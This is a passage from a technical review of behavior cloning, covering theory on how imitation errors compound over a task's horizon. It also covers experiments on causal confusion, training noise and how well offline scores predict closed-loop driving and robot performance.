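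These results are evidence against treating $T^2\varepsilon$ as a forecast. They also left no room for the reweighting method to improve on plain cloning, so the benchmarks could not confirm that it helps in the setting it was designed for.

### Counting recorded runs

The regimes assume unlimited data, so they leave out how many demonstrations a learner needs. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that this number need not grow with the horizon. A simple special case explains why their result is consistent with the quadratic bound.

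Take a deterministic expert and a finite collection Π of deterministic policies that includes the expert's own. The learner receives n independent recordings of complete runs and picks any policy that agrees with every recorded action. At least one such policy exists, because the expert is realizable. For each policy, let $p$ be the probability that it disagrees with the expert at least once during an expert run. A policy with a given $p$ agrees with all n recordings with probability

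$$(1-p)^n\;\le\;e^{-pn}$$

There are |Π| policies in the collection, so the chance that any policy with at least this $p$ passes the test is no more than $|\Pi|e^{-pn}$. Setting this chance equal to a small number δ shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the selected policy has

$$p\;\le\;\frac{\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

With a million policies, 1,000 recordings and δ = 5%, $p$ is at most about 1.7%, regardless of the number of steps. If the total reward for a run lies between 0 and R, the policy earns at most $Rp$ less than the expert on average, because it earns the same reward in every run where it never disagrees with the expert. This bound grows with the number of steps only if R does.

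The chance that a run contains any disagreement, $p$, always lies between ε and $T\varepsilon$. If a developer uses the recordings only to conclude that ε is at most $\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)/n$, and then multiplies by $T^2$, the result assumes that the policy disagrees in every step of its bad runs and also in only one step of each, which no policy can do. If a policy disagrees only once in each bad run, ε is $p/T$, so $T^2\varepsilon$ is $Tp$, the same as the bound from counting whole runs with rewards of up to 1 per step.

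Foster, Block and Misra proved their result for behavior cloning with logarithmic loss, which is $-\ln q$ when the policy gives probability $q$ to the expert's action. Their analysis covers policies that output probabilities and classes as large as those of neural networks, provided the class isn't too complex for the amount of data. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) summarizes the bounds for finite classes. Up to constants and with per-step rewards, the policy's expected total reward falls short of the expert's by at most $T\ln|\Pi|/n$ for a deterministic expert and $T\sqrt{\ln|\Pi|/n}$ for a random one. Halving the bound takes twice as many recordings if the expert is deterministic and four times as many if it is random.

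Foster, Block and Misra also ran experiments on standard reinforcement learning tasks and on text generation, and reported that the results supported the practical relevance of their theory. Such experiments can show that the assumptions are reasonable for the tasks tested, but not how often a robot's camera and network are good enough to make a human operator's policy realizable.

Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues had proved an apparently opposite result in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020). For tasks with a finite number of states |S|, the loss can be of the order of $|S|T^2/n$ whatever method the learner uses, even with a deterministic expert. Their policy class contains every possible policy, so the expert is realizable, yet the loss can still grow with the square of the horizon.

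What separates the results is whether a policy may follow a different rule at every step. With |A| possible actions, there are $|A|^{|S|}$ deterministic rules that ignore the time, and the logarithm of that number doesn't depend on T. If the policy may use a different rule at each step, there are $|A|^{|S|T}$ possibilities, and the logarithm is $T|S|\ln|A|$. Putting this into the bound of Foster, Block and Misra gives

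$$T\cdot\frac{T|S|\ln|A|}{n}=\frac{T^2|S|\ln|A|}{n}$$

which has the same $T^2$ as the result of Rajaraman and colleagues. A recording of what the expert does in some state at step 5 provides no information about the right action in the same state at step 6, so a longer task contains more to learn. Most driving and robot policies apply one network at every step, which puts them closer to the case with a single rule.

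The lower bound of Rajaraman and colleagues holds even if the learner can ask the expert for actions during its own runs. This is consistent with the recoverability theorem, because an early mistake in a worst-case task can lose all later reward, making $u$ as large as T. Once the learner is in a state it can't recover from, asking the expert doesn't restore that reward.

### When no policy fits the recordings

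The argument for selecting a policy works only if some available policy agrees with every recorded run. If the best available policy has a per-step error of 0.001, more recordings will identify it more reliably, but its chance of leaving the expert's path can stay at 63% over 1,000 steps. The quadratic bound is most relevant in this situation, which is called misspecification.

*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) covers models that generate a sequence one piece at a time. It proves that under ordinary training with logarithmic loss, the learned model's error, relative to that of the best model in its class, grows with the length of the sequence. A more robust version of the training objective limits this growth to roughly linear, and no step-by-step objective can do better in the worst case. A learner can in principle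 avoid the growth entirely by using the data in another way, but the paper gives evidence that this can require an impractical amount of computation.

There is therefore no conflict with Foster, Block and Misra, whose theorem assumes that the policy class contains the expert (realizability). The theorems' bounds depend differently on the horizon because they describe different learners. A developer who wants to rely on the more favorable bound needs a reason to believe that realizability holds. A small held-out error isn't enough when the task is long, because at T = 1,000, an error of 0.1% per step is compatible with a policy that fails to match most complete runs.

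Noise in the recordings creates a different obstacle. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) considers an expert whose actions are replaced by corrupted ones with probability η, while the learner wants to match the clean expert. The paper proves that every method that uses only the recordings can need an amount of data that grows exponentially with the horizon. Its upper bound on the difference between two clean policies contains the factor

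$$\frac{1}{(1-\eta)^{T+2}}$$

multiplied by the difference between their noisy versions. With 5% corruption and 100 steps, this factor is about 187. A related calculation makes the growth easier to understand: only $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%, of such runs would contain no corrupted action.

This result also does not contradict the theorem of Foster, Block and Misra. Their theorem allows the expert to act at random, but the learner tries to match the policy that produced the recordings, randomness included. A learner that must separate good actions from occasional slips has a harder problem. Human operators do make slips, but the exponential result is for the worst case, and many slips are easy to recognize or have no lasting effect.

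### Continuous actions and exponential growth

Counting how often a policy disagrees with the expert makes sense for a choice between left and right, but little sense for a steering angle. A policy that outputs 3.02 degrees where the expert chose 3.00 counts as disagreeing, and differences this small will occur at almost every step. Under the earlier definitions, ε is then close to 1 and all the bounds are useless, even though the car may drive well.

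One remedy is to divide the range of actions into bins and predict the bin. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* analyzes this approach. The learner can then match the expert's bin exactly, but rounding adds an error at each step. Another remedy is to measure the distance between the learner's action and the expert's, then determine how far the resulting paths drift apart. That drift depends on how the physical system responds to small disturbances.

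Small errors can compound even in a stable system, where disturbances die out by themselves. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning When Actions Are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that a smooth deterministic imitator's error in rollouts can exceed its error on the expert's states by a factor that grows exponentially with the horizon. This can happen even when the expert is smooth and deterministic and the effects of disturbances shrink exponentially.

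A small example shows how a policy can destabilize a stable system. Let $x$ be a robot's distance from the demonstrated path and let

$$x_{t+1}=0.5\,x_t+a_t$$

The expert always chooses $a=0$, so any disturbance halves at every step. The expert also starts on the path, and its recordings contain only $x=0$. Now suppose the learned policy is $a=0.001+1.5x$. Its error on the recorded state is only 0.001, and a held-out test will confirm this. In a rollout, however,

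$$x_{t+1}=2x_t+0.001$$

and the distance from the path is about 1 after 10 steps and over 1,000 after 20. The harm comes from the slope of 1.5, which determines how the policy responds away from the path and which the recordings don't constrain.

In this example, a sensible developer could prefer a policy with no slope. The theorem is stronger because it covers a family of systems and experts that look alike in the recordings but require different responses away from the path. No smooth, deterministic rule based on the current state is safe for all of them. The theorem doesn't apply to policies that aren't smooth, that use more than the current state, or whose randomness depends strongly on the state. It also doesn't apply to experts whose recordings spread out enough to show the necessary responses. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie offer as support experiments on the benefit of more complex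 policies, and suggest that this may help explain why such policies are popular in robotics.

In action chunking, a popular technique, the policy observes the state once, predicts the next $k$ actions and carries them out. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) compares worst-case error growth with and without chunking. For a policy that uses only the current state, errors can grow as $2^T$ over $T$ steps. With chunks of length $k$, they grow no faster than a constant times $(k+1)^{T/k}$, provided that the policy fits the expert well over the whole chunk. Over 20 steps, $2^T$ is about a million, while $(k+1)^{T/k}$ is 1,296 for chunks of five actions and 121 for chunks of ten.

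The same paper proves that a delayed policy, which predicts each action from an earlier state, gets exactly the same reduction, so having fewer decisions doesn't explain the gain. Using past states weakens the loop in which each error immediately affects the next action. The proviso about fit matters because ten actions can be much harder to predict than one. A robot that carries out a fixed chunk also can't respond to a surprise until the chunk ends.

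These exponential results are compatible with the horizon-free guarantee because the two kinds of theorem measure accuracy differently. Foster, Block and Misra require the learned policy to give whole runs nearly the same probabilities as the expert does. Two deterministic policies whose actions always differ by 0.001 never produce the same run, so by that measure they are as far apart as possible. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie count such policies as nearly equal on the expert's states, then study the effect of feeding those small differences back into the system.

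The way a robot carries out actions can also change the size of the problem. In many robots, the policy outputs a target position, and a PD (proportional-derivative) controller converts it into motor forces. The controller's stiffness sets how hard it pulls toward the target, and its damping sets how strongly it resists motion. *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control* (Seo, 2026) derives a bound on the risk of failure that multiplies validation loss, a form of held-out error, by how much the controller amplifies errors. The product also includes an allowance for limited data.

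In the simplest version, a unit mass follows a target whose position contains continuous white noise. The variance of the position error is proportional to stiffness divided by damping, so doubling the stiffness doubles the variance even if the policy's errors stay the same. Seo's analysis gives the tightest bound for soft, strongly damped controllers and the loosest for stiff, weakly damped ones. A developer who compares controllers by validation loss alone can therefore choose the wrong one. This ranking is of upper bounds, and it assumes that errors at different steps are independent, which is doubtful for a learned policy that repeats a mistake whenever it sees the same input.

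### Good performance and accurate estimates

Most of these theorems bound how well a learner will do under stated assumptions. But a developer with a finished policy needs to predict its performance from its offline score, and the upper bound of Foster, Block and Misra isn't enough for that by itself. It guarantees a good policy if the expert is realizable and there are enough recordings, but a policy trained under those conditions could still have a misleading per-step score, and the theorem doesn't include a way to check that the conditions hold.

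The $T^2\varepsilon$ bound applies to a finished policy, however the developer trained it. Given ε, it limits the extra cost without assuming anything about what happens away from the expert's path. The $TCu\varepsilon$ bound can be much tighter, but C depends on how often the policy visits each state, which expert recordings alone don't show.

A score for whole runs gives more direct information. Suppose that the expert and the policy are deterministic, choose from a finite set of actions, and disagree somewhere in a fraction $p$ of expert runs. They behave identically in the remaining runs, so the policy's true success rate is within $p$ of the expert's. If the developer tests a policy on 300 independent held-out runs and finds no disagreement, then with 95% confidence $p$ is below 1%, and the policy's success rate is at most one percentage point below the expert's under the conditions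 of the recordings. This is because a policy with $p=1\%$ would pass such a test only about 5% of the time. The guarantee applies to the estimate itself, and the developer doesn't need to know whether the expert was realizable.

Logarithmic loss provides a similar guarantee for policies that choose at random. If a policy gives the expert's actions the probabilities $q_1,\dots,q_T$ in an expert run, it will reproduce all of those actions with probability

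$$q_1q_2\cdots q_T=e^{-L},\qquad L=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln q_t$$

Let $\bar L$ be the average of L over expert runs. Since the average of $e^{-L}$ is at least $e^{-\bar L}$, the policy leaves a deterministic expert's path with probability at most $1-e^{-\bar L}$. Even a small average loss of 0.001 per step makes $\bar L$ equal to 1 over 1,000 steps, which gives a bound of 63%. Lowering the bound to 1% requires a loss of about 0.00001 per step. If the expert picks between two actions with equal probability, even a perfect copy has a loss of $\ln 2$, or 0.69, at every such choice, so this calculation can't show that the copy is accurate.

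When $p$ is large, expert recordings don't contain the information that a better estimate would need. For example, the earlier policy, which leaves the expert's path in 63% of its runs, could be driving on either of two roads that look the same from the center of the lane. On one, the edge slopes so that the car rolls back into the lane and completes the trip, which makes the true success rate 100%. The other road has a ditch, so the rate is 37%. The expert's recordings are the same on both roads, so any offline estimate based on them is also the same and must be wrong by at least 31 percentage points on one of the roads.

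## Experiments that isolate the effect of feedback

The proofs bound the worst case, and an experiment can measure how close a particular task comes to it. The cleanest design trains two policies that differ in one respect, then compares their held-out errors and their rollouts. Researchers have most often varied whether the policy's input includes information about its recent actions.

### Copying the last action

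Suppose a camera records a driver ten times a second, and once a minute the driver brakes for ten seconds at a red light. The driver's action changes in only two of the 600 frames in each minute, once when the driver starts braking and once when the driver lets go. A policy that ignores the road and repeats the driver's previous action therefore agrees with the driver on 598 of the 600 frames, or 99.7%. In a rollout, however, the policy repeats its own previous action, so it holds the throttle or the brake the whole time, depending on which it started with.

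De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, tested this on five simulated tasks: MountainCar, where a weak car has to get up a hill; Hopper, a one-legged robot; and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. The experts were programs trained by reinforcement learning. For each task, the researchers trained two networks with the same architecture on the same demonstrations. One network also received the expert's previous action, as an extra number in MountainCar and Hopper and as a small symbol on the screen in the Atari games. The other received random noise in place of the number, or the unaltered screen.

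All the policies reached a held-out error near zero. Policies that weren't given the previous action approached the expert's reward as the number of demonstrations grew, while those given it needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In Pong, the network given the previous action had lower held-out loss but also lower reward, so a developer choosing between the two networks by held-out loss would have picked the one that played worse.

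A further experiment confirmed that the extra input caused the loss of reward. De Haan and colleagues trained a network to act with any subset of its inputs by hiding a random subset during training. They then ran it with different subsets of inputs available and favored the subsets that earned a high reward. On MountainCar and Hopper, within tens of runs, the search settled on a subset without the previous action, which recovered most of the lost reward. In Pong, it kept the parts of the picture that encoded the ball and paddles and dropped the part that encoded the symbol.

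The recordings alone could not have shown which inputs to drop. In MountainCar, the previous action carried 0.654 bits of information about the expert's next action, while the two inputs the expert used carried 0.377 and 0.707 bits. Given the preceding state and action, all three figures fell below 0.03 bits, because the car's new position and speed follow from the old ones. A standard algorithm for finding causes in recorded data would have ruled out all three inputs as causes. Some intervention is needed, but it can be modest. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, decide which inputs to mask by varying the starting state of a run, without asking the expert for more answers. They applied the method to two small control tasks.

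These tests deliberately add the troublesome input, as *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) points out. In practice, it usually enters through a history of observations, since a network given several recent images can infer what the car has just been doing. De Haan and colleagues reproduce an example from Wang and colleagues, who trained networks to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Adding the car's past positions to the input improved the held-out score from 0.989 to 0.834, where lower is better. But the distance driven fell from 269 to 145, human interventions rose from 1.30 to 2.94, and collisions rose from 3.38 to 6.49. The collision counts varied a great deal (the larger has a spread of 5.72), but all three driving measures got worse.

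### Cars that stop and do not restart

A car's current speed can cause the same trouble when a driving policy receives it as input. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) trained networks in CARLA, a driving simulator. Each network received one camera image, a command such as "take the next right", and the car's speed, which it needed in order to learn when to accelerate or brake. But the training data include many frames in which the expert is waiting at a red light, with zero speed and no throttle. The network learns to associate zero speed with no throttle, so it may fail to start again after stopping. Codevilla and colleagues call this the inertia problem.

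The expert in this experiment was a program that knew the exact position of every car and pedestrian. Policies were trained on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of its driving. A run was counted as a standstill failure if the car stood still, without using the throttle, for at least the last eight seconds before time ran out. The share of these failures rose with the amount of training data, and in most conditions the success rate was highest with only 10 hours. The extra hours mostly repeated common situations and strengthened the learned association between being stopped and remaining stopped, even though more data usually reduces overfitting.

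As a remedy, the researchers also trained the network to predict the car's speed from the image. This pushed the image-processing part of the network to pick up visual signs of speed, such as free space ahead or the state of a traffic light, so that the policy would depend less on the speed input. The table gives the percentage of successful runs, averaged over three repetitions. A run failed if the car had a significant collision or ran out of time.

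| Traffic | Training conditions, without speed prediction | Training conditions, with it | New town and weather, without it | New town and weather, with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92 | 97 | 66 | 90 |
| Regular | 72 | 83 | 54 | 56 |
| Dense | 28 | 42 | 13 | 24 |

The two-point gain in regular traffic in the new town is no larger than the spread between repetitions, but the gain on its empty streets is far too large to be noise. The comparison isolates the cause less well than the experiment with the hidden inputs, because the additional task changes everything the network learns from images. The task also didn't remove the problem, as some cars still failed to restart.

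### A causal error or covariate shift?

De Haan and colleagues call the failure *causal misidentification*. The policy relies on something that accompanies the expert's action and ignores what causes it. Their example is a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network that sees the dashboard can learn to brake when the light is on, even though the light is an effect of braking. They trace the misleading correlation to the previous state and action, which they treat as a confounder, a common cause that makes two things look directly related.

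Spencer and colleagues reply that nothing in these tests is hidden from the learner. Confounding would mean that the expert acts differently in a state that an experimenter has set up than in the same state when it arises by itself. In symbols, there is no confounding if

$$P(a_t\mid \mathrm{do}(s_t)) = P(a_t\mid s_t)$$

where $\mathrm{do}(s_t)$ means that someone sets the state by intervention. They argue that this equation holds when the learner observes all the variables, so that behavior cloning would find the right policy given unlimited data that covered every state. On their account, the failure comes from too little data or an unsuitable model, together with feedback. The learner's errors collect in states that are rare for the expert, and its own actions then make those states common.

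The example of the driver at the red light fits this account. The recordings do contain the frame where the light has just turned green, the previous action was to brake, and the driver releases the brake. A policy that got this frame right would drive away. But only one frame in 600 is like this, so getting it wrong barely raises held-out error. In a rollout, a car that copies its last action reaches the same situation, keeps braking, and never drives away.

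Spencer and colleagues also ran their benchmark tests of plain cloning with the previous action added to the policy's input. On MountainCar, the clone scored −107.8 without the previous action and −105.4 with it, against the expert's −99.6, so the extra input did no harm. On Walker2d, a simulated walking robot, the extra input cut the average score from 5,349 to 4,451 and more than doubled the spread between runs. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, scores fell from 3,353 to 2,919, a small drop compared with their spread. Scores on four other tasks changed little.

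These results show that the extra input need not do harm when training is good, at least on simple tasks. They don't refute de Haan and colleagues more generally, because the comparison leaves out both the Atari games and Hopper with the added action. The drop on Walker2d is also in the direction that causal misidentification predicts, although the spreads overlap.

Plain cloning already does so well on these benchmarks that Spencer and colleagues consider them too easy to reproduce the failures engineers see in practice. They ask for tests with adjustable difficulty in which the learner can't fully match the expert, and in which the standard score is $\varepsilon_\pi$, the learner's disagreement with the expert on the states the learner visits.

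Which explanation is right matters most for choosing a remedy. If the recordings contain the decisive frames, a developer may be able to fix the policy with a better model or by giving those frames more weight. Otherwise, someone has to run the policy or ask the expert. The dispute matters much less for judging a finished policy, because both sides agree that a policy can have low held-out error and still perform badly.

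### When the expert knows something the learner does not

Spencer and colleagues accept that a real confounder would cause failure even with unlimited data. For instance, a driver may slow down because of a horn that the camera can't record. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) gives an algorithm for deciding whether imitation is possible when the expert and the learner observe different things. In many tasks, though, the learner can discover the missing information during the run. For example, a robot that doesn't know how slippery the floor is will find out after a few steps.

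*Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) reduced this situation to a game with five levers, one of which is correct for the whole run. The expert knows which lever is correct and pulls it most of the time. The learner doesn't know, but after each pull it gets a signal, sometimes false, of whether the lever was correct. It sees the full history of pulls and signals, so it should be able to find the correct lever by trying them.

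A learner trained only on the expert's recordings can get this badly wrong. In the recordings, a pull is strong evidence about the correct lever, because the expert made it. In a rollout, the learner's first pull is a guess, but a cloned policy treats the guess as though it were an expert's choice. Suppose the expert pulls the correct lever 90% of the time and each of the others 2.5% of the time, and the signal is right 70% of the time. The learner pulls lever 1 at random and gets the signal "wrong". For lever 1 against any other lever, the odds are then

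$$\underbrace{\frac{0.9}{0.025}}_{\text{from the pull}}\times\underbrace{\frac{0.3}{0.7}}_{\text{from the signal}}\approx 15$$

This gives lever 1 about a 79% probability of being correct, despite the evidence against it. A learner that treats the pull as its own action leaves out the factor of 36 and gets about 10%. The cloned policy pulls lever 1 again, counts that pull as further evidence, and becomes increasingly confident that lever 1 is correct.

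In one setting that Swamy and colleagues tested, the cloned policy was still right in only one run out of five after 2,000 steps, the same as guessing. The learner that discounted its own pulls matched the expert in every setting where the signal carried any information. Both learners had the same history and the same knowledge of how the expert behaves. They differed only in whether they accounted for who had made the earlier pulls, so the experiment separates the effect of feedback from that of missing information.

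Cloning did work in some settings, and the boundary between success and failure was sharp. A calculation like the one above shows that a policy cloned from the 90% expert escapes from a wrong lever only if the signal is right at least about 97% of the time. If the expert is right only 60% of the time, each pull is weaker evidence, and a signal that is right about 86% of the time is enough. Swamy and colleagues likewise found that cloning succeeded over a wider range when the expert made more errors. Such an expert also spends more time in the situations the learner will get into, which keeps the ratio C between their state distributions small.

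The next experiments used two simulated robots that had to run at a target speed. The expert had access to the target. On HalfCheetah, the learner received only a signal that it was going too fast or too slowly, and on Ant it received the target only at step 200. Giving a cloned policy the last five steps of history lowered its average performance on both robots. The same history caused no sharp decline in policies trained with DAgger, a method in which the expert supplies the right action for states the learner has reached. Each method had four training runs, so the exact differences are uncertain, but the pattern agrees with the results of the lever game.

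### Large differences between neighboring checkpoints

Feedback can also make two almost identical policies behave differently. Neural networks usually learn by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each weight adjustment from a small random batch of examples, so each adjustment contains some noise. Block, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*, measured how this noise affects the rollouts of cloned policies.

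They made the conditions as favorable to cloning as they could. The expert and the simulator were deterministic, the learner's network was large enough to reproduce the expert, and the data consisted of 900 runs for training and 100 held-out runs, each 1,000 steps long. On Walker2d, they tested the policy after every update to its weights during part of training, always from the same 20 starting positions. The reward could change by more than 50% of its maximum between consecutive updates, while the held-out loss varied by less than 1% of its range.

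The starting positions, simulator and training data were the same, so only feedback can turn such a small change in the weights into such a large change in reward. A slightly different push from a leg leads to a slightly different next state, and after many steps one robot is walking and the other has fallen over. Block and colleagues illustrate this with a cliff. As the weights move away from their ideal values, the held-out loss rises smoothly, but the reward drops suddenly once the weights are far enough off for the robot to lose its balance. Noise in training repeatedly moves the weights back and forth across this threshold.

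The researchers tried 278 variations of the training method. Bigger networks and the usual remedies for overfitting didn't stop the swings, nor did fresh expert runs at every training step, so the cause wasn't a lack of data. Reducing the noise did help, either through larger batches or through smaller adjustments, but both make training more expensive. The cheapest effective remedy was to run the policy with an average of its recent weights. If $\theta_t$ stands for the weights after adjustment $t$, the average $\tilde\theta_t$ follows

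$$\tilde\theta_{t+1}=(1-\gamma)\,\tilde\theta_t+\gamma\,\theta_{t+1}$$

with a small $\gamma$ (again not a discount factor). Noise in successive adjustments largely cancels, which keeps the averaged weights away from the edge of the cliff. Averaging reduced the swings in every setup they tested and never reduced performance.

The size of the effect depends on the task. The swings were much milder on Ant and on Humanoid, a simulated human figure. Block and colleagues also mention an independent check in which the swings were harmless for a simulated quadcopter. The swings faded toward the end of training, as the adjustments shrank to zero. This helps explain how Spencer and colleagues got a good average score on Walker2d, the task on which Block and colleagues concentrated.

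Codevilla and colleagues found a similar sensitivity when they compared whole training runs. They trained the same driving network 12 times on the same data, changing only the random seed, and report that success rates in dense traffic differed by up to 42%. Starting from weights pretrained on ordinary photographs reduced the largest difference from 42% to 38% in dense traffic and from 23% to 4% on empty streets. Of two policies they examined closely, one crashed into other vehicles more often, while the other tended to stop for no reason and run out of time.

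When held-out loss is flat, a developer may thus save a checkpoint that performs far worse than the one just before it. Testing many checkpoints in rollouts would reveal the difference, but the developer would then need to run new rollouts of the best-scoring checkpoint to get an estimate free of selection bias.

### Newer models and familiar shortcuts

Vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a verbal instruction into robot actions, are much larger than the networks in these experiments, but recent tests show that they also learn shortcuts from demonstrations. In *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), every demonstration of a food-packing task began with two burgers on the table, and the operator always packed one burger before the fries, so whenever one burger remained, the fries came next. When the researchers began a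 test with a single burger, the models acted as if they had already packed one.

Joint positions offer a shortcut more like copying the previous action, since a robot's posture reflects the movements it has just made. *A Causality-aware Infer-diagnose-refine Framework for Test-time Modality Adaptation in VLA Models* (2026) cites earlier work suggesting that policies rely on joint positions and underuse the camera when the robot passes from one phase of a movement to the next. The right action changes at these moments, as it does when the traffic light turns green.

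Neither finding comes from repeating de Haan and colleagues' experiment on a large model. The burger test changes the scene before the robot has acted, so it shows that the model learned a shortcut but not that feedback makes the problem worse. The work on joint positions examines the robot's current readings, whereas the earlier experiments added past actions or past observations to the input.

Benchmarks for vision-language-action models have also been criticized as too easy. Most of these models succeed in more than 95% of runs on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks. Yet when *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) replaced a bottle of salad dressing with a can of alphabet soup, a model told to pick up the salad dressing reached for the soup. This overoptimism differs from that of a low held-out error because the 95% comes from rollouts. Those rollouts closely resembled the training runs, so a model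 could do well by replaying familiar movements.

### From simulators to physical systems

Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulators, because a simulator can start two policies from exactly the same position and subject them to the same events. Any difference in the outcome must then come from the policies. A physical robot never repeats a run exactly, so if one checkpoint does worse than a neighboring checkpoint, part of the difference might come from a slightly moved object, a warmer motor or different light.

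The same control makes it hard to predict the size of the effect outside the simulator. Block and colleagues' walking robot moved without random disturbances. Real disturbances might make the boundary between walking and falling less sharp, which would make neighboring checkpoints look more alike, or they might push the robot into unfamiliar states more often. Block and colleagues call it an open question whether a system without noise behaves much like the same system with noise.

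The experts were also unusually consistent. Codevilla and colleagues' driving program kept to the center of its lane at 35 km/h on straight roads and never changed lanes or overtook. Human drivers vary more, so their recordings may include more recoveries, but also more mistakes and more actions taken for reasons that don't appear on camera. The simulated results could therefore overstate or understate the gap for a policy trained on human driving. Codevilla and colleagues did not study transfer from simulation to real roads, so the 24% success rate in simulated dense traffic is not an estimate of the rate on a real street.

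## Studies that compare offline scores with performance in execution

The experiments on feedback show that a policy with a low held-out error can fail, but they do not show how often developers who rely on that error will misjudge a policy. To measure this, researchers score many policies both offline and in rollouts and calculate how well the two scores agree.

These studies usually report a correlation coefficient, which lies between −1 and 1. Pearson's coefficient, r, measures how closely the scores follow a straight line. Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, uses only the order of the policies. It is −1 if a lower error always goes with a higher success rate, and near 0 if the error doesn't help to order the policies.

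### Steering error and completed trips

In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) made one of the first large comparisons of offline scores with driving performance. They trained 45 networks in the CARLA simulator, varying the amount of data, network depth and training method, and tested each one on 25 trips at each of 11 stages of training. The main results come from a town and weather that were not in the training data. The networks controlled only the steering, and the expert program controlled the throttle and brake, so the results leave out mistakes in speed control.

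When the held-out recordings came from a single forward camera and undisturbed expert driving, squared steering error had a correlation of only −0.39 with the success rate (the paper omits the minus sign). Two of the networks had similar errors, yet one crashed on every trip and the other completed most of them. The one that crashed could follow a straight road for a while but got the timing or direction of turns wrong.

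Codevilla and colleagues calculated the correlation of 0.39 after discarding the half of the saved networks with the worst offline scores. Narrowing the range of scores lowers a correlation. If scores offline and in execution were normally distributed, for example, a correlation of 0.57 over all the networks would drop to 0.39 in the better half. The lower figure is still the relevant one for most developers, because they often have to choose between good networks and seldom need help rejecting very bad ones.

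The study also checked, for six design decisions in each of two towns, whether the option with the lowest squared error drove best. These decisions included how much data to use and how to regularize the network. The lowest-error option drove best in 6 of the 12 cases, while picking at random would have been right in nearly five on average. In the training town, the regularization method with the lowest error completed 19 of its 25 trips, while the one with the highest error completed 23. With only 25 trips per option, some of the disagreements between squared error and driving performance may be due to chance.

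The same error measure was much more informative on different recordings. When the held-out data included stretches in which the researchers had disturbed the expert's steering, the correlation rose to 0.54. With images from two side cameras, turned 30 degrees to the left and right, it reached 0.77. A side camera on a car in the middle of its lane records roughly what the forward camera would if the car had veered off course, so the error on these images partly measures how well the network recovers. Pomerleau had altered camera images to train, rather than test, a network's ability to recover.

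This is the study's best evidence that missing states weaken the correlation, because neither the driving tests nor the error measure changed. The comparison is imperfect because the offline score determines which half of the networks is discarded, so each coefficient describes a somewhat different set of networks.

Using a different error measure helps if a developer has only forward images. The correlation with success was 0.61 for absolute error, 0.65 for how often the network confused left, straight and right, and 0.64 for the number of frames on which the error was large relative to the expert's steering angle. With a tolerance of 10%, this last measure identified the best driver in 10 of the 12 design decisions.

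### What an average leaves out

Average accuracy is misleading partly because most driving is easy. Codevilla and colleagues tested how well three networks could predict from real dashboard videos whether the driver would accelerate, brake, turn left or turn right. The weakest network was right on 78.0% of frames and the strongest on 83.3%, but on turns their scores were 32.4% and 50.7%. All three networks were right on about 90% of the frames where the car went straight, and turns are too small a share of the data for the 18-point difference to affect the average much.

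An average also ignores the order in which errors occur. If a car traveling at 10 meters per second points one degree too far left for ten seconds, it ends up about 1.7 meters off course. If the error switches between left and right every tenth of a second, the car never strays by more than two centimeters. The average size of the error is one degree in both cases. For this reason, Codevilla and colleagues tried adding up errors over successive frames, but to their surprise this didn't improve the correlation.

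Distance from the expert's action doesn't separate safe choices from dangerous ones, as with the policies that pass or hit the tree. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) gives the example of merging on a freeway, where moving into the left or right lane can have the same error even if one lane is free and the other has a car in it. A careful expert's recordings also contain few examples of recovering from mistakes, a gap that the side cameras partly filled.

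### Scores that count crashes and progress

Many driving models now predict a path for the next few seconds instead of a steering angle. For these models, the traditional offline error is the distance between the predicted path and the one the human driver took. Researchers call such a test open-loop because the car never carries out the prediction.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, describe how researchers came to distrust this measure. Dauner and colleagues found in 2023 that it had no meaningful correlation with closed-loop driving, and the planner that ranked first offline in a competition that year drove poorly in closed loop. Li and colleagues showed in 2024 that a simple network could match the best distance scores on a standard set of recordings using only the car's own speed and acceleration, with no information about the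 road or other traffic. The network did well because a car's path over the next few seconds mostly continues its present motion, much as a driver's next action usually repeats the last one.

A newer benchmark, NAVSIM, gives points for safety and progress. It takes a path planned for four seconds, plays it against the recorded movements of other road users, and calculates the PDM score (for Predictive Driver Model):

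$$\text{PDM score}=\text{NC}\times\text{DAC}\times\frac{5\,\text{TTC}+2\,\text{C}+5\,\text{EP}}{12}$$

NC measures whether the car avoids collisions that would be its fault, DAC whether it stays on the drivable area, TTC whether it keeps enough time before a possible collision, C comfort, and EP progress along the route. Because NC and DAC multiply the other terms, a crash can reduce the whole score to zero, however close the path is to the human driver's.

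Wang and colleagues collected other researchers' published results for planners tested both offline and on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark with 220 short routes in CARLA. Its driving score multiplies the share of the route the car completes by a penalty for each infraction, such as 0.6 for hitting another vehicle. The table gives the rank correlations they report. The ideal correlation is −1 for distance and 1 for the other scores.

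| Offline score | Planners | ρ with closed-loop driving score |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the human driver's path | 7 | −0.36 |
| PDM score | 8 | 0.90 |
| Progress alone (EP) | 8 | 0.83 |
| Staying on the drivable area (DAC) | 8 | 0.71 |
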